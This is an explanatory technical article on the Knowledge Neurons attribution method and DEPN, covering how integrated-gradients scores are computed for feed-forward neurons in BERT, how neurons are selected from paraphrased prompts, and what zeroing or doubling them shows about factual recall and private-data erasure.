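# Knowledge Neurons and DEPN: Finding the Neurons Behind Recalled Facts and Private Data in Language Models

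## Feed-forward layers, neurons and the idea of a stored fact

A knowledge neuron is a single unit in a language model that a scoring method has identified as raising the probability of the right answer to one factual question, such as what the capital of Ireland is. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term and the method. DEPN (Wu and colleagues, 2023) adapts the score to private data such as phone numbers, then switches off the highest-scoring units. Both methods assume that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, stores facts in small, identifiable parts of its feed-forward layers.

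Researchers want to locate stored facts mostly for practical reasons. Some of the facts a model gives are out of date or were never right, and changing a few units would take far less computation than training the model again. Training text also contains personal details. Dai and colleagues tried to erase four relations (place of birth, citizenship, occupation and place of work) because these typically express sensitive information about people. Locating facts would also help explain how models can correctly complete a sentence about a country's capital without anyone having programmed in a table of capitals.

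### From text to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, the model that Dai and colleagues studied, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. The smaller version has 12 blocks and vectors of 768 numbers. Each block contains an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer.

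Attention moves information between positions. In "The capital of Ireland is ___", the vector at the blank starts with no information about Ireland. The attention layer computes a weight for each position and adds a weighted mixture of information from the other positions to the blank's vector. The feed-forward layer then applies the same transformation to the vector at each position separately.

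Both layers add their output to the vector rather than overwriting it. The vector becomes a running total of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. After the last block, the model multiplies this total by an output matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Leaving aside some rescaling between layers, each score is a sum of contributions from the model's components, so it makes sense to ask how much of the score for "Dublin" came from one component.

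To train BERT to fill in blanks, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a mask token, and had the model recover the originals from the text on both sides. GPT-style models learn to predict the next token using only the text to its left. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, uses the terms masked and autoregressive for the two types. BERT can fill in "___ is the capital of Ireland" as easily as "The capital of Ireland is ___", while a GPT-style model needs the answer to come last. Dai and colleagues scored neurons at the position of the blank. Next-token models have no blank, so a result about BERT has to be tested separately on them.

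### The feed-forward layer in numbers

Dai and colleagues write the layer as

FFN(h) = gelu(hW₁)W₂

where h is the vector that enters the layer, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, and gelu is a curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes strongly negative ones to nearly zero. (The formula omits some constant terms.) In the smaller BERT, W₁ turns 768 numbers into 3,072 and W₂ turns the 3,072 back into 768. Each of those 3,072 intermediate units is a neuron, so the 12 layers together contain 36,864 of them.

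Every neuron owns one column of W₁, its input weights kᵢ, and one row of W₂, its value vector vᵢ. Its activation aᵢ is gelu(h · kᵢ), a single number that is large when h points in the same direction as the input weights. The layer's output is then

FFN(h) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

which is the same formula, regrouped by neuron.

In a toy example, a layer has two neurons and the stream holds two numbers, which are the scores for the only two words in the vocabulary, "Dublin" and "Cork", in that order. The layer receives the vector h = (1, 2), so "Cork" starts with the higher score. Neuron 1 has input weights (2, 0) and value vector (1, 0). Neuron 2 has input weights (1, −1) and value vector (0, 1).

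For neuron 1 the match with the input is 1×2 + 2×0 = 2, and gelu(2) = 1.95. For neuron 2 it is 1×1 + 2×(−1) = −1, and gelu(−1) = −0.16. The output is 1.95 × (1, 0) − 0.16 × (0, 1) = (1.95, −0.16). Adding that to h gives (2.95, 1.84), and softmax gives "Dublin" a probability of 75%. Now set one activation at a time to zero and let the rest of the computation run:

| Run | Activation of neuron 1 | Activation of neuron 2 | Stream after the layer | Probability of "Dublin" |
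|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.95 | −0.16 | (2.95, 1.84) | 75% |
| Neuron 1 zeroed | 0 | −0.16 | (1.00, 1.84) | 30% |
| Neuron 2 zeroed | 1.95 | 0 | (2.95, 2.00) | 72% |

A different sentence would produce a different h, and so different activations from the 1.95 and −0.16 here. The weights (kᵢ and vᵢ) stay the same for every sentence once training ends. Zeroing neuron 1's activation during one run doesn't change the model, while replacing its value vector with zeros has the same effect on that run and every later one. Dai and colleagues change activations to test what a neuron does, and change value vectors to edit the model. DEPN varies activations while keeping the weights fixed, so some descriptions are wrong to present it as a way of tracing how training updates a model's parameters.

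Most newer models use SwiGLU, a gated variant of the layer in which each activation is the product of two terms instead of the single term in BERT. The layer's output is still a sum of weighted value vectors, as Ye, Suzuki and colleagues note in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

### Reading the layer as a memory

The regrouped formula resembles a lookup. The input weights act as keys that are matched against a query, and each value vector contributes to the output in proportion to how well its key matches. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the inventors of the transformer pointed out this analogy in 2017. The resemblance is purely formal and holds equally well for a layer of random weights, so learning what a trained model's keys and values contain requires examining them.

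Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, did that with a 16-layer next-token model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, 160 in all. For each neuron, they ran every opening stretch of every training sentence through the model and kept the 25 that produced the highest activation. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered between 65% and 80% of the texts. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly shallow. For example, one neuron in the first layer had its highest activations on texts ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 upward, the patterns were mostly about topics. One neuron's texts were about television shows, and another's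 contained phrases expressing that someone or something is part of a group.

Geva and colleagues interpreted each value vector by multiplying it by the model's output matrix, which ranks the whole vocabulary from the words the neuron pushes up most to those it pushes down most. They then compared the top-ranked word with the word that came next in the neuron's strongest trigger text. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never agreed, but this result is hard to interpret because the comparison assumes that all layers encode words in the same way, an assumption they call naive. In the upper layers agreement rose to about 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing, though the words still did not match for most neurons. One neuron in layer 15 has "each" as its top word, and "each" was the next word in 68% of its 50 strongest trigger texts.

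They also checked how neurons combine. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons in a layer, between 10% and 50% of the total. In at least 68% of cases, the top word of the layer's summed output was not the top word of any single neuron. If the layer is a memory, then its output is mostly a blend of many entries. When at least one neuron did agree with the layer, the word was a very common one such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time.

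The experiment examined which words tend to follow which stretches of text, rather than facts. The closest it came to a relational fact (a triple of subject, relation and object, such as Ireland, capital, Dublin) was the neuron for "part of", which responds to a relation but is not tied to a particular subject or object. The evidence on keys and values is also correlational. Geva and colleagues deleted words from the input to see how activations changed, but they did not base their case on switching neurons off and observing the effect on the prediction. They expected the findings to hold for BERT but left others to test this.

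Another reason to be careful with trigger texts is that the pattern people see in them can change with the dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues found this "interpretability illusion" in BERT when they compared a unit's top ten sentences from different datasets, according to Vijayakumar's (2023) survey of work on feed-forward activations, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers*. Ye and colleagues found feed-forward neurons in newer models about as interpretable as the features of sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to break activations into simpler parts. But an untrained network can also look fairly interpretable on one of their tests, which measures how well a simple classifier can pick up properties such as sentiment from the activations. Neurons in the Gemma-2-2B model scored 0.83, and those in a randomly initialized transformer scored 0.80.

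Dai and colleagues moved from word patterns to facts, hypothesizing that feed-forward memories store factual knowledge and that particular neurons express it. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows that such storage is possible. It describes how to build by hand a feed-forward layer that holds a table of triples, with three neurons for each pair of subject and answer, and proves that the layer always returns the right answer. Whether ordinary training produces anything so orderly is an empirical question on which researchers still disagree. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) counts the work on finding and editing facts as strong evidence that feed-forward layers are a site of factual storage. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that the weights contain patterns of word use that do not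 amount to knowledge.

### Influence, necessity and storage

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims about a neuron: that it influences the answer, that the answer depends on it, and that its weights store the fact.

Influence is the weakest claim and the easiest to show. A neuron has influence if changing its activation changes the probability of "Dublin". Both neurons in the toy layer meet this test, although zeroing neuron 2 lowers the probability by only three percentage points.

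A neuron is necessary for a fact if the model no longer gives the answer without it. Neuron 1 passes this test, since "Cork" overtakes "Dublin" when its activation is set to zero, but neuron 2 fails. In a real model, the test can mislead in both directions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that setting activations to zero can push a model into states that never occur in normal use, so the answer may fail for reasons unrelated to the fact. A common alternative is to substitute the neuron's average activation or its activation on some other text. The primer also describes self-repair, in which later layers make up for the missing component, so a neuron that normally carries the answer can look unnecessary.

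For erasing private data, the most important claim is that a neuron stores the information, and neither of the other tests establishes this. Suppose attention has already brought "Dublin" to the blank with a higher score than any other city, and a neuron only raises the scores of all city names above those of words like "the". Zeroing that neuron would stop the model from answering "Dublin", so the neuron is necessary. But its weights don't distinguish Dublin from Paris, and erasing them would remove no information about Ireland.

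*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports something similar after applying Dai and colleagues' scoring method to one layer of a different model. Zeroing the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. According to the paper, those neurons push the output toward function words, and attention supplies the fact. It compares them to a highway sign, which can be altered to redirect traffic even though it doesn't contain the destination. The test covered 20 prompts, and the paper leaves open whether the neurons found in BERT are of the same kind.

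At the other extreme, *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for neurons that respond to one person or thing across many differently worded prompts, and found them mainly in early layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing one such neuron removed the model's recall of facts about its entity without affecting recall about other entities. For most entities, activating a single neuron was enough to restore correct answers, even when the prompt didn't mention the entity. This is unusually clean evidence that a neuron can be necessary and sufficient for recall, although the effects varied across model families. It doesn't show that the neuron stores the facts. An early neuron for Ireland might only identify the country, while weights in later layers hold its capital, currency and population. Deleting that neuron would then do little to help correct the capital alone.

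## How the Knowledge Neurons method scores one neuron

The Knowledge Neurons score measures a neuron's influence on the answer to one prompt. Dai and colleagues adapted it from integrated gradients, a technique that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Integrated gradients was designed to divide the credit for a network's output among its inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph. Dai and colleagues instead divide the credit among neurons inside the network.

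### From a prompt to a score

Take the fact (Ireland, capital, Dublin). The prompt is "The capital of Ireland is ___", and BERT gives "Dublin" some probability of filling the blank. On the way to that prediction, each neuron produces an activation at the blank. Dai and colleagues write this actual value as w̄. (The letter w usually stands for a weight, but here it is an activation.)

Now force one neuron's activation to some other value w and let the rest of the model run. The probability of "Dublin" becomes a function of that one number, P(w). P(w̄) is the model's ordinary probability, and P(0) is the probability with the neuron zeroed. The attribution score is

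Attr = w̄ × ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

where P′ is the gradient, the rate at which P rises as w increases. As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation αw̄ sweeps from 0 to its actual value. The integral is the average gradient over the sweep, and multiplying it by w̄ converts an average rate into a total change. A positive score means that the neuron raised the probability of the answer, and a negative score means that it lowered it.

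A computer can't evaluate the gradient at every point, so Dai and colleagues use 20 evenly spaced ones:

Attr ≈ (w̄/20) × [P′(w̄/20) + P′(2w̄/20) + … + P′(w̄)]

If the neuron's actual activation is 2, the method sets it to 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2.0. At each value, the model runs forward to get the probability and then backward to get the gradient. The backward run is the same calculation that training uses to find how each number in a network affects the output. The score is the average of the 20 gradients, multiplied by 2.

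### Why one gradient is not enough

It would take less compute to calculate the gradient once, at the actual activation, and multiply it by that activation. But this fails when the curve has levelled off there. Suppose P(w) = sigmoid(10w − 5), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the actual activation is 1.

| Activation w | Probability P(w) | Gradient P′(w) |
|---|---|---|
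| 0 | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.076 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 2.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.924 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.07 |

Gradient times value gives the neuron a score of only 0.07, even though the neuron raises the probability of the answer from under 1% to over 99%. The score is low because nearly all of the rise happens in the middle of the sweep, away from the single point where the gradient is measured. The integral and the 20-step sum both give 0.99.

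Sundararajan and colleagues use a more extreme example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so it assigns the input no credit even though the output depends entirely on that input.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the true integral, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000 because its output was highly nonlinear. The Knowledge Neurons method uses 20 steps, the bottom of the usual range. If P jumped from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring steps, the sum could miss the jump and give a score near zero. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the sum with the actual change in the output, and adding steps if the two differ.

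For single neurons in real models, the curve seems to be much straighter than the one in the table. In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) shifted the activations of randomly chosen neurons by up to 10 in either direction and recorded the probability of the correct answer at every step of 0.2. They called a neuron linear if, for shifts of up to 2, the correlation between the shift and the change in probability was at least 0.95. In the smaller BERT, 96% of the neurons met this criterion. On a perfectly straight line, gradient times value equals the integral, so the sweep probably makes little difference for most single neurons. But the criterion allows some curvature. Between 0 and 1, the curve w² has a correlation of 0.97 with a straight line, yet gradient times value at w = 1 is 2, while the true change is 1.

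Zhao and colleagues also compared how well several methods recovered the slopes measured in this way. In the smaller BERT, the correlation with the measured slopes was 0.74 for integrated gradients and −0.89 for the plain gradient. Multiplying the plain gradient by the sign of the activation raised its correlation to 0.9998. The negative correlation is odd, because the gradient of a nearly straight line is its slope. A possible explanation is that the measured slopes count a move away from zero as an increase, which flips the sign for every neuron with a negative activation. The 0.74 does not necessarily mean that integrated gradients performed poorly, because the Knowledge Neurons score estimates a neuron's total contribution, which depends on the size of its activation as well as on the slope. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, integrated gradients took 19 seconds on average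 and the plain gradient took 0.15 seconds.

### For one neuron, the score is the effect of zeroing it

The formula simplifies when only one neuron moves. Substitute u = αw̄. As α goes from 0 to 1, u goes from 0 to w̄, and du = w̄ dα, so

Attr = ∫₀^w̄ P′(u) du = P(w̄) − P(0)

The last step uses the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which adding up a function's slope over an interval gives its total change over that interval. The score therefore equals the drop in the answer's probability when the neuron's activation is set to zero, whatever the shape of the curve. This also holds for negative activations. The two neurons in the previous section's toy layer score 0.45 and 0.03, the drops in the probability of "Dublin" when each was zeroed.

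This makes the score easy to interpret, but zeroing a high-scoring neuron on the same prompt measures the same quantity again, so it is not an independent check.

The identity also shows a weakness in using probabilities. Suppose a neuron adds 2 to the model's score for "Dublin" before the softmax, and only one other word has a significant probability. If "Dublin" leads by 1, zeroing the neuron lowers its probability from 73% to 27%, for an attribution score of 0.46. If "Dublin" leads by 7, zeroing the neuron lowers the probability from 99.9% to 99.3%, for an attribution score of 0.006. The neuron adds 2 in both cases, but in the second the whole sweep lies where the softmax is nearly flat. Attribution scores are therefore hard to compare between facts, and Dai and colleagues set their cut-off relative to the highest score on each prompt.

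Taken literally, the formula is also a strange way to compute this number. Zeroing the neuron gives the exact result with one extra run of the model, while a 20-step sweep takes 20 forward and 20 backward runs and only approximates it.

### Scaling a whole layer at once

The sweep takes less computation if it scales all the neurons in a layer together, from zero to their actual values. A single backward pass then gives the gradients for all 3,072 neurons, so a prompt needs only 20 passes for each of the 12 layers.

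Dai and colleagues almost certainly computed the scores by scaling all the neurons in a layer together, although the formula in their paper changes one neuron while holding the others fixed. The published run time is strong evidence for this. They report an average of 13.3 seconds to find the neurons for a fact with nine prompts. Scaling one layer at a time takes 12 × 20 × 9 = 2,160 gradient passes, or about 160 per second. Scaling each of the 36,864 neurons separately would take 6.6 million passes, or about 500,000 per second, far more than the V100 graphics cards they used could manage. An independent reimplementation, *knowledge neurons*, has a similar run time. According to its documentation, the full dataset of 27,738 facts takes about a day on a decent graphics card, which is around three seconds per fact.

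The difference matters most when neurons can stand in for each other. Suppose that either of two neurons is enough to produce the answer:

P = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

where a and b are their activations, both equal to 1. P is 1 if either activation is 1, and falls to 0 only if both are 0. Sweep a from 0 to 1 while b stays at 1, and P is 1 the whole way, so the first neuron scores 0. By symmetry the second scores 0 too. Both look irrelevant, although zeroing the pair would wipe out the answer.

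Sweeping the two neurons together keeps a = b = α. The gradient of P with respect to a is 1 − b, which equals 1 − α along this sweep and averages 0.5. Each neuron therefore scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to the full change in P from 0 to 1.

Joint scaling can therefore detect a neuron that has a backup, but the score no longer predicts the effect of zeroing that neuron. Suppose instead that the answer needs both neurons, so that P = ab. The gradient with respect to a is now b, which equals α along the sweep and averages 0.5. Each neuron scores 0.5, as before, but zeroing either one now takes the probability from 1 to 0 instead of leaving it unchanged.

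Sundararajan and colleagues discuss another case, in which the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3. The first input is always the smaller one on the joint sweep, so it gets all the credit. The Shapley-Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over every order, which gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

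| Output | Values of a and b | Scores, one at a time | Scores, scaled together | Scores, Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), either is enough | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| ab, both are needed | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| min(a, b), the smaller one counts | 1 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

When neurons interact only weakly, it hardly matters whether they are scaled together or one at a time. The two neurons in the toy layer score 0.45 and 0.04 when scaled together, and 0.45 and 0.03 when scaled separately. In real models, Zhao and colleagues found that the response became less linear as they shifted more neurons at once, although the average correlation was still at least 0.7 with 4,096 neurons. A single gradient is therefore less accurate for a whole layer than for one neuron, and this is a better reason to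 use 20 steps than any that applies to a single neuron.

Scaling one layer at a time still misses some backups. If the second neuron is in a different layer and doesn't depend on the first, it stays fully active while the method scales the first neuron's layer, so the first neuron scores 0 again.

### The axioms behind integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method with axioms because they did not trust the available experiments. A common test was to alter the highest-scoring pixels of an image and see how far the prediction fell. But the prediction might fall simply because the network had never seen such an unnatural image. They could not think of an empirical test that separated a faulty attribution method from a misbehaving network or from the side effects of altering the data. Instead they listed properties that any reasonable method should have:

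- Sensitivity: if the input differs from the baseline in one feature and the output differs too, that feature gets a nonzero score. (The baseline is the starting point of the sweep.)
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however they are built inside.
- Completeness: the scores add up to the output at the actual input minus the output at the baseline.
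- Dummy: a feature that the output doesn't depend on at all scores zero.
- Linearity: if one network's output is a weighted sum of two others', its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values and equal baselines, they get equal scores.

Plain gradients fail sensitivity, as the flat curve showed. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, two rival techniques of the time, satisfy sensitivity but fail implementation invariance. Integrated gradients satisfy all six. Of these, completeness is the most helpful for interpreting a score because, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it gives meaning to the score's size and sign.

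The axioms apply to the inputs of a network, and some hold only in a weaker form for neurons. Completeness holds for neurons varied together in the same sweep, so the 3,072 scores from one layer add up to the change in probability when that whole layer is switched on at the blank. Scores from different layers come from separate sweeps, so their sum does not give the change from switching on those layers together.

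Implementation invariance holds less well, because neurons are part of the implementation. Two copies of neuron 1, each with the same input weights and half the value vector, could replace it in the toy layer without changing the layer's output. But zeroing one copy would lower the probability of "Dublin" by only 22 percentage points, whereas zeroing the original lowered it by 45. A fact spread over many neurons can therefore give each of them a low score, even if the model recalls it as reliably as a fact that depends on one neuron.

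Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that the axioms single out their method. Many paths lead from a baseline to an input. One could, for example, raise the first feature before the second and add up gradients along the way. They claimed that only such path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that the straight line is the only path that also respects symmetry. But the theorem they cited for the first claim comes from work on cost sharing, which assumes that more demand never lowers a project's cost and that nobody pays a negative share, and neither assumption holds for neural networks. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that this claim is false as stated, using a counterexample in which the path doubles back on itself. They repaired it by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity,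 which rules out negative scores for a function that never falls on the way from the baseline to the input.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the straight line as a natural choice because several different sets of axioms lead to it, but notes that each proof limits in advance which kinds of method and path are eligible.

The choice of path doesn't matter when only one neuron moves. There is only one line from 0 to w̄, and completeness by itself determines that the neuron's score is P(w̄) − P(0). The choice matters for the Knowledge Neurons method only because the method appears to move thousands of neurons together.

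### Why the sweep starts at zero

Every attribution score is relative to a baseline. If the sweep starts at some value w′ instead of 0, the single-neuron identity becomes P(w̄) − P(w′), so the score measures how much P changes when the activation is w̄ rather than w′.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. They use a black picture for images and a vector of zeros in place of each word for text. An activation of zero contains no signal in the literal sense that the neuron adds none of its value vector to the layer's output, but the model's output may not be near zero. With one layer switched off at the blank, the other eleven may still give "Dublin" a high probability. The scores in that layer then add up to only the small difference between this probability and the one the model gives with the layer on.

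Zero also poorly represents the normal state of a neuron that is active on almost every text. As a comparison for their own method, Dai and colleagues picked neurons by activation alone. The average activation of these neurons was 2.47 on prompts expressing the fact and 2.24 on random prompts. For such a neuron, a sweep from zero includes the effect of the whole 2.47, whereas a sweep from its average would include only the last 0.23, the part that depends on the prompt.

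The method makes the opposite error with neurons that contribute by being inactive. Suppose a neuron that pushes the model toward "Cork" is usually active but has an activation of zero on this prompt. Its inactivity makes "Dublin" more likely, but its score is zero because the sweep starts and ends at zero. Lundstrom and colleagues describe the same problem in images. With a black baseline, the black pixels in a picture of a blackbird get no credit for the label "blackbird". The remedies they list include averaging the scores from a black and a white baseline, and using real training images as baselines.

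Later papers differ in the starting value they use. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) keeps the zero baseline and the 20 steps and applies them to image models. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) writes the formula with a general starting value. *Truth Neurons* (2025), which searches for neurons that help a model tell true statements from false ones, starts the sweep from the neuron's activation on a baseline input.

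*How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) had already extended integrated gradients to hidden neurons with a method called conductance. Conductance gradually changes the network's input from a baseline to its actual value and measures how much of the resulting change in the output passes through each neuron. The neuron therefore takes only values that some scaled-down input would produce. The Knowledge Neurons method instead keeps the prompt fixed and sets the activations directly, which can create combinations of activations that no prompt would produce.

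### One answer token, at one position

The score is calculated from a single probability, so the answer has to be a single token, such as "Dublin". "Buenos Aires" doesn't work because it needs at least two blanks, each with its own probability and its own set of activations. Dai and colleagues list this as a limitation. The reimplementation in *knowledge neurons* has the same restriction for BERT, but for GPT-style models it calculates the integrated gradients once for each token of the answer and takes the average. A neuron that matters only for the first token of a four-token name then gets a quarter of the score it would get for that token alone. DEPN uses a different method to handle longer sequences such as phone numbers.

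The method also scores neurons only at the blank. Each neuron has a separate activation at every position in the text, so if the prompt about Ireland takes up eight tokens, BERT's feed-forward layers compute 294,912 activations and the method scores 36,864 of them. In the last block, the other activations don't affect the prediction at the blank, because no attention layer follows to carry information there. In earlier blocks, however, a neuron that is active at the word "Ireland" might supply information that attention later brings to the blank, and the method would not score that contribution. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* describes entity neurons, mainly in early layers, which show that such contributions can determine whether a model recalls a fact at all.

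## From scores to a short list of neurons, and what the list did in BERT

An attribution score ranks neurons on a single prompt, and a neuron can rank highly for reasons unrelated to the fact. For example, it might respond to the wording by raising the score of every proper noun after "is". Dai and colleagues call such neurons false positives. To remove them, they compare prompts that express the same fact in different words, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and "Ireland's capital, ___". A neuron that helps with the fact should keep scoring highly when the wording changes, while one that responds to a particular phrasing should not.

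### How the selection works

The selection has four steps:

1. Write several prompts that express the fact in different ways.
2. Compute every neuron's attribution score on each prompt.
3. On each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score.
4. Of these, keep the neurons that pass step 3 on more than a certain share of the prompts, initially 70%.

Suppose a fact has nine prompts. If the highest score on one of them is 0.10, the cut-off for that prompt is 0.02. A neuron that passes the cut-off on seven of the nine prompts (78%) stays on the list, and one that passes on six (67%) doesn't.

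For each relation, Dai and colleagues start at 70% and raise or lower the share by 5 percentage points at a time until the average fact has between 2 and 5 neurons. At 65%, the neuron that passed on six prompts would return to the list. The small number of neurons per fact is therefore partly a product of the procedure, and is weak evidence of how many neurons BERT uses to recall a fact. The first version of the paper, from April 2021, used fixed thresholds of 0.3 times the top score and 50% of the prompts, and its lists averaged 5.99 neurons. So the lists can be short without a target range, but their length still depends on the thresholds.

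Neurons below the cut-off can also contribute more in total than those above it. Suppose the top neuron scores 0.05, which puts the cut-off at 0.01. If four neurons are above the cut-off and score 0.03 on average, they add up to 0.12, while a hundred neurons below it that score 0.005 each add up to 0.5.

The filter could also keep a neuron that raises the scores of city names in general, because all the prompts for a fact have the same subject, relation and answer. Excluding it would require prompts that ask about a different fact in the same words, such as "The capital of France is ___". The documentation of *knowledge neurons*, the independent reimplementation, lists such negative examples as future work.

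### The facts and the model

The prompts come from ParaRel, a dataset that Elazar, Kassner and colleagues built to test whether models give the same answer when a question is reworded (*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, 2021). They started with the prompts in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), an earlier test of factual recall with one template per relation. They added paraphrases from an automatically generated collection, Wikipedia sentences and their own knowledge of English, which brought the total to 328 templates for 38 relations. Dai and colleagues dropped relations with fewer than four templates, leaving 34 relations and 27,738 facts, and ran the method on the smaller BERT, which has 36,864 neurons.

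BERT fails to recall many of these facts. Elazar and colleagues made the task easier by limiting the model's choices to the answers that occur in the data for each relation. Even so, the smaller BERT answered 45.8% of facts correctly with the original template and 27.0% correctly with every template. For 37% of facts, no template produced the right answer. The attribution method still works in these cases because it uses only the probability of the correct answer, however low. A "knowledge neuron" can therefore be one that slightly raised the probability of an answer BERT never gave.

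Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, later found other problems with ParaRel. In nine relations, more than a fifth of the entries have an answer that overlaps with the subject, as in "Nokia N9 is produced by Nokia". A model can get these right by copying part of the prompt, so the neurons behind the answer may have more to do with copying than with recalling the fact. Some entries appear twice, and others give two different answers for the same subject. In the relation for official languages, 280 of the 900 entries had one of these two problems, and Hagström and colleagues removed the relation. An average over ParaRel therefore includes cases that have little to do with factual recall, though this doesn't invalidate the experiments in BERT.

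### What ended up on the lists

The published method selected 4.13 neurons per fact on average, mostly in the top layers. This fits Geva and colleagues' finding that upper-layer neurons respond more to topics than to surface wording. But the method itself favours the upper layers, because it scores neurons only at the blank, and attention has to bring information about Ireland there before those neurons can respond to it.

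Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. So about 30% of a typical list also appears on the list for another fact with the same relation. Those neurons can't be specific to one fact, but they might be specific to a relation, a type of answer, or an answer that both facts share.

Lists for facts with different relations rarely overlap, but two of the few lists that Dai and colleagues printed in the 2021 version do. Neuron 1122 in layer 10 is on the lists for both (Azerbaijan, capital, Baku) and (Kurt Schwertsik, place of birth, Vienna). The two facts have only one thing in common, which is that both answers are capital cities. A neuron that promotes cities, or capitals, would explain this better than a neuron that stores either fact.

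*Darkness Visible* found far more overlap in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Eight neurons were each among the 20 highest-scoring for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, whose answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Taking the top 20 on a single prompt is a looser selection than the one in BERT, which used a paraphrase filter, so some of the difference may come from the filter rather than the model.

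### Zeroing and doubling the neurons

To test whether the selected neurons affect recall, Dai and colleagues set their activations to zero and, in a separate run, doubled them. In the published version, zeroing lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling raised it by 31.17%. The 2021 version has larger effects, and both sets of figures are still in circulation:

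| Version | Cut-off (share of top score) | Prompts a neuron must pass | Neurons per fact | Effect of zeroing | Effect of doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 0.3 | more than 50% | 5.99 | −37.03% | +46.42% |
| Published, 2022 | 0.2 | 70%, then adjusted | 4.13 | −29.03% | +31.17% |

These are relative changes, which needn't change the model's answer. If BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 60%, a 29% fall leaves it at about 43%. Even if "Cork" started at 20% and gained all of the lost probability, it would reach only 37%, and BERT would still answer "Dublin". A fall from 2% to 1.4% on a question that BERT was already getting wrong is about the same relative change. Dai and colleagues didn't report how often zeroing changed the top answer, so the experiment shows that the neurons influence the probability of the correct answer, but not whether BERT needs them to get the answer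 right.

For comparison, Knowledge Neurons also selected neurons by activation instead of attribution score. Zeroing these lowered the probability of the correct answer by 1.47%, and doubling them lowered it by 1.27%. This comparison is weak for two reasons, despite the large gap between 29% and 1%.

The attribution score already approximates the effect of zeroing, so choosing neurons by their scores on ParaRel prompts and then zeroing them on ParaRel prompts was bound to produce a larger drop than almost any other way of choosing them. The result confirms that the approximation works and that the effects of several neurons add up. Doubling the activations adds little further evidence. If the probability changes almost linearly with the activation, as Zhao and colleagues found for most single neurons, doubling must raise it by about as much as zeroing lowers it.

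The other reason is that selecting by activation tends to pick neurons that are strongly active on almost any text. The neurons selected here were nearly as active on random prompts as on prompts expressing the fact. A tougher comparison for BERT would be to zero the knowledge neurons of another fact with the same relation. If zeroing the neurons for France's capital lowered the probability of "Dublin" almost as much as zeroing those for Ireland's capital, the neurons would be tied to capitals in general.

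The 2021 version does test specificity, though with unrelated facts. Zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer to an unrelated question by 0.39%, and doubling them lowered it by 0.15%. The *knowledge neurons* reimplementation got similar results with uncased BERT, apart from a slightly larger effect on unrelated facts. Its documentation suggests that some of the "unrelated" pairs may have expressed the same fact, which is plausible given the duplicates in ParaRel.

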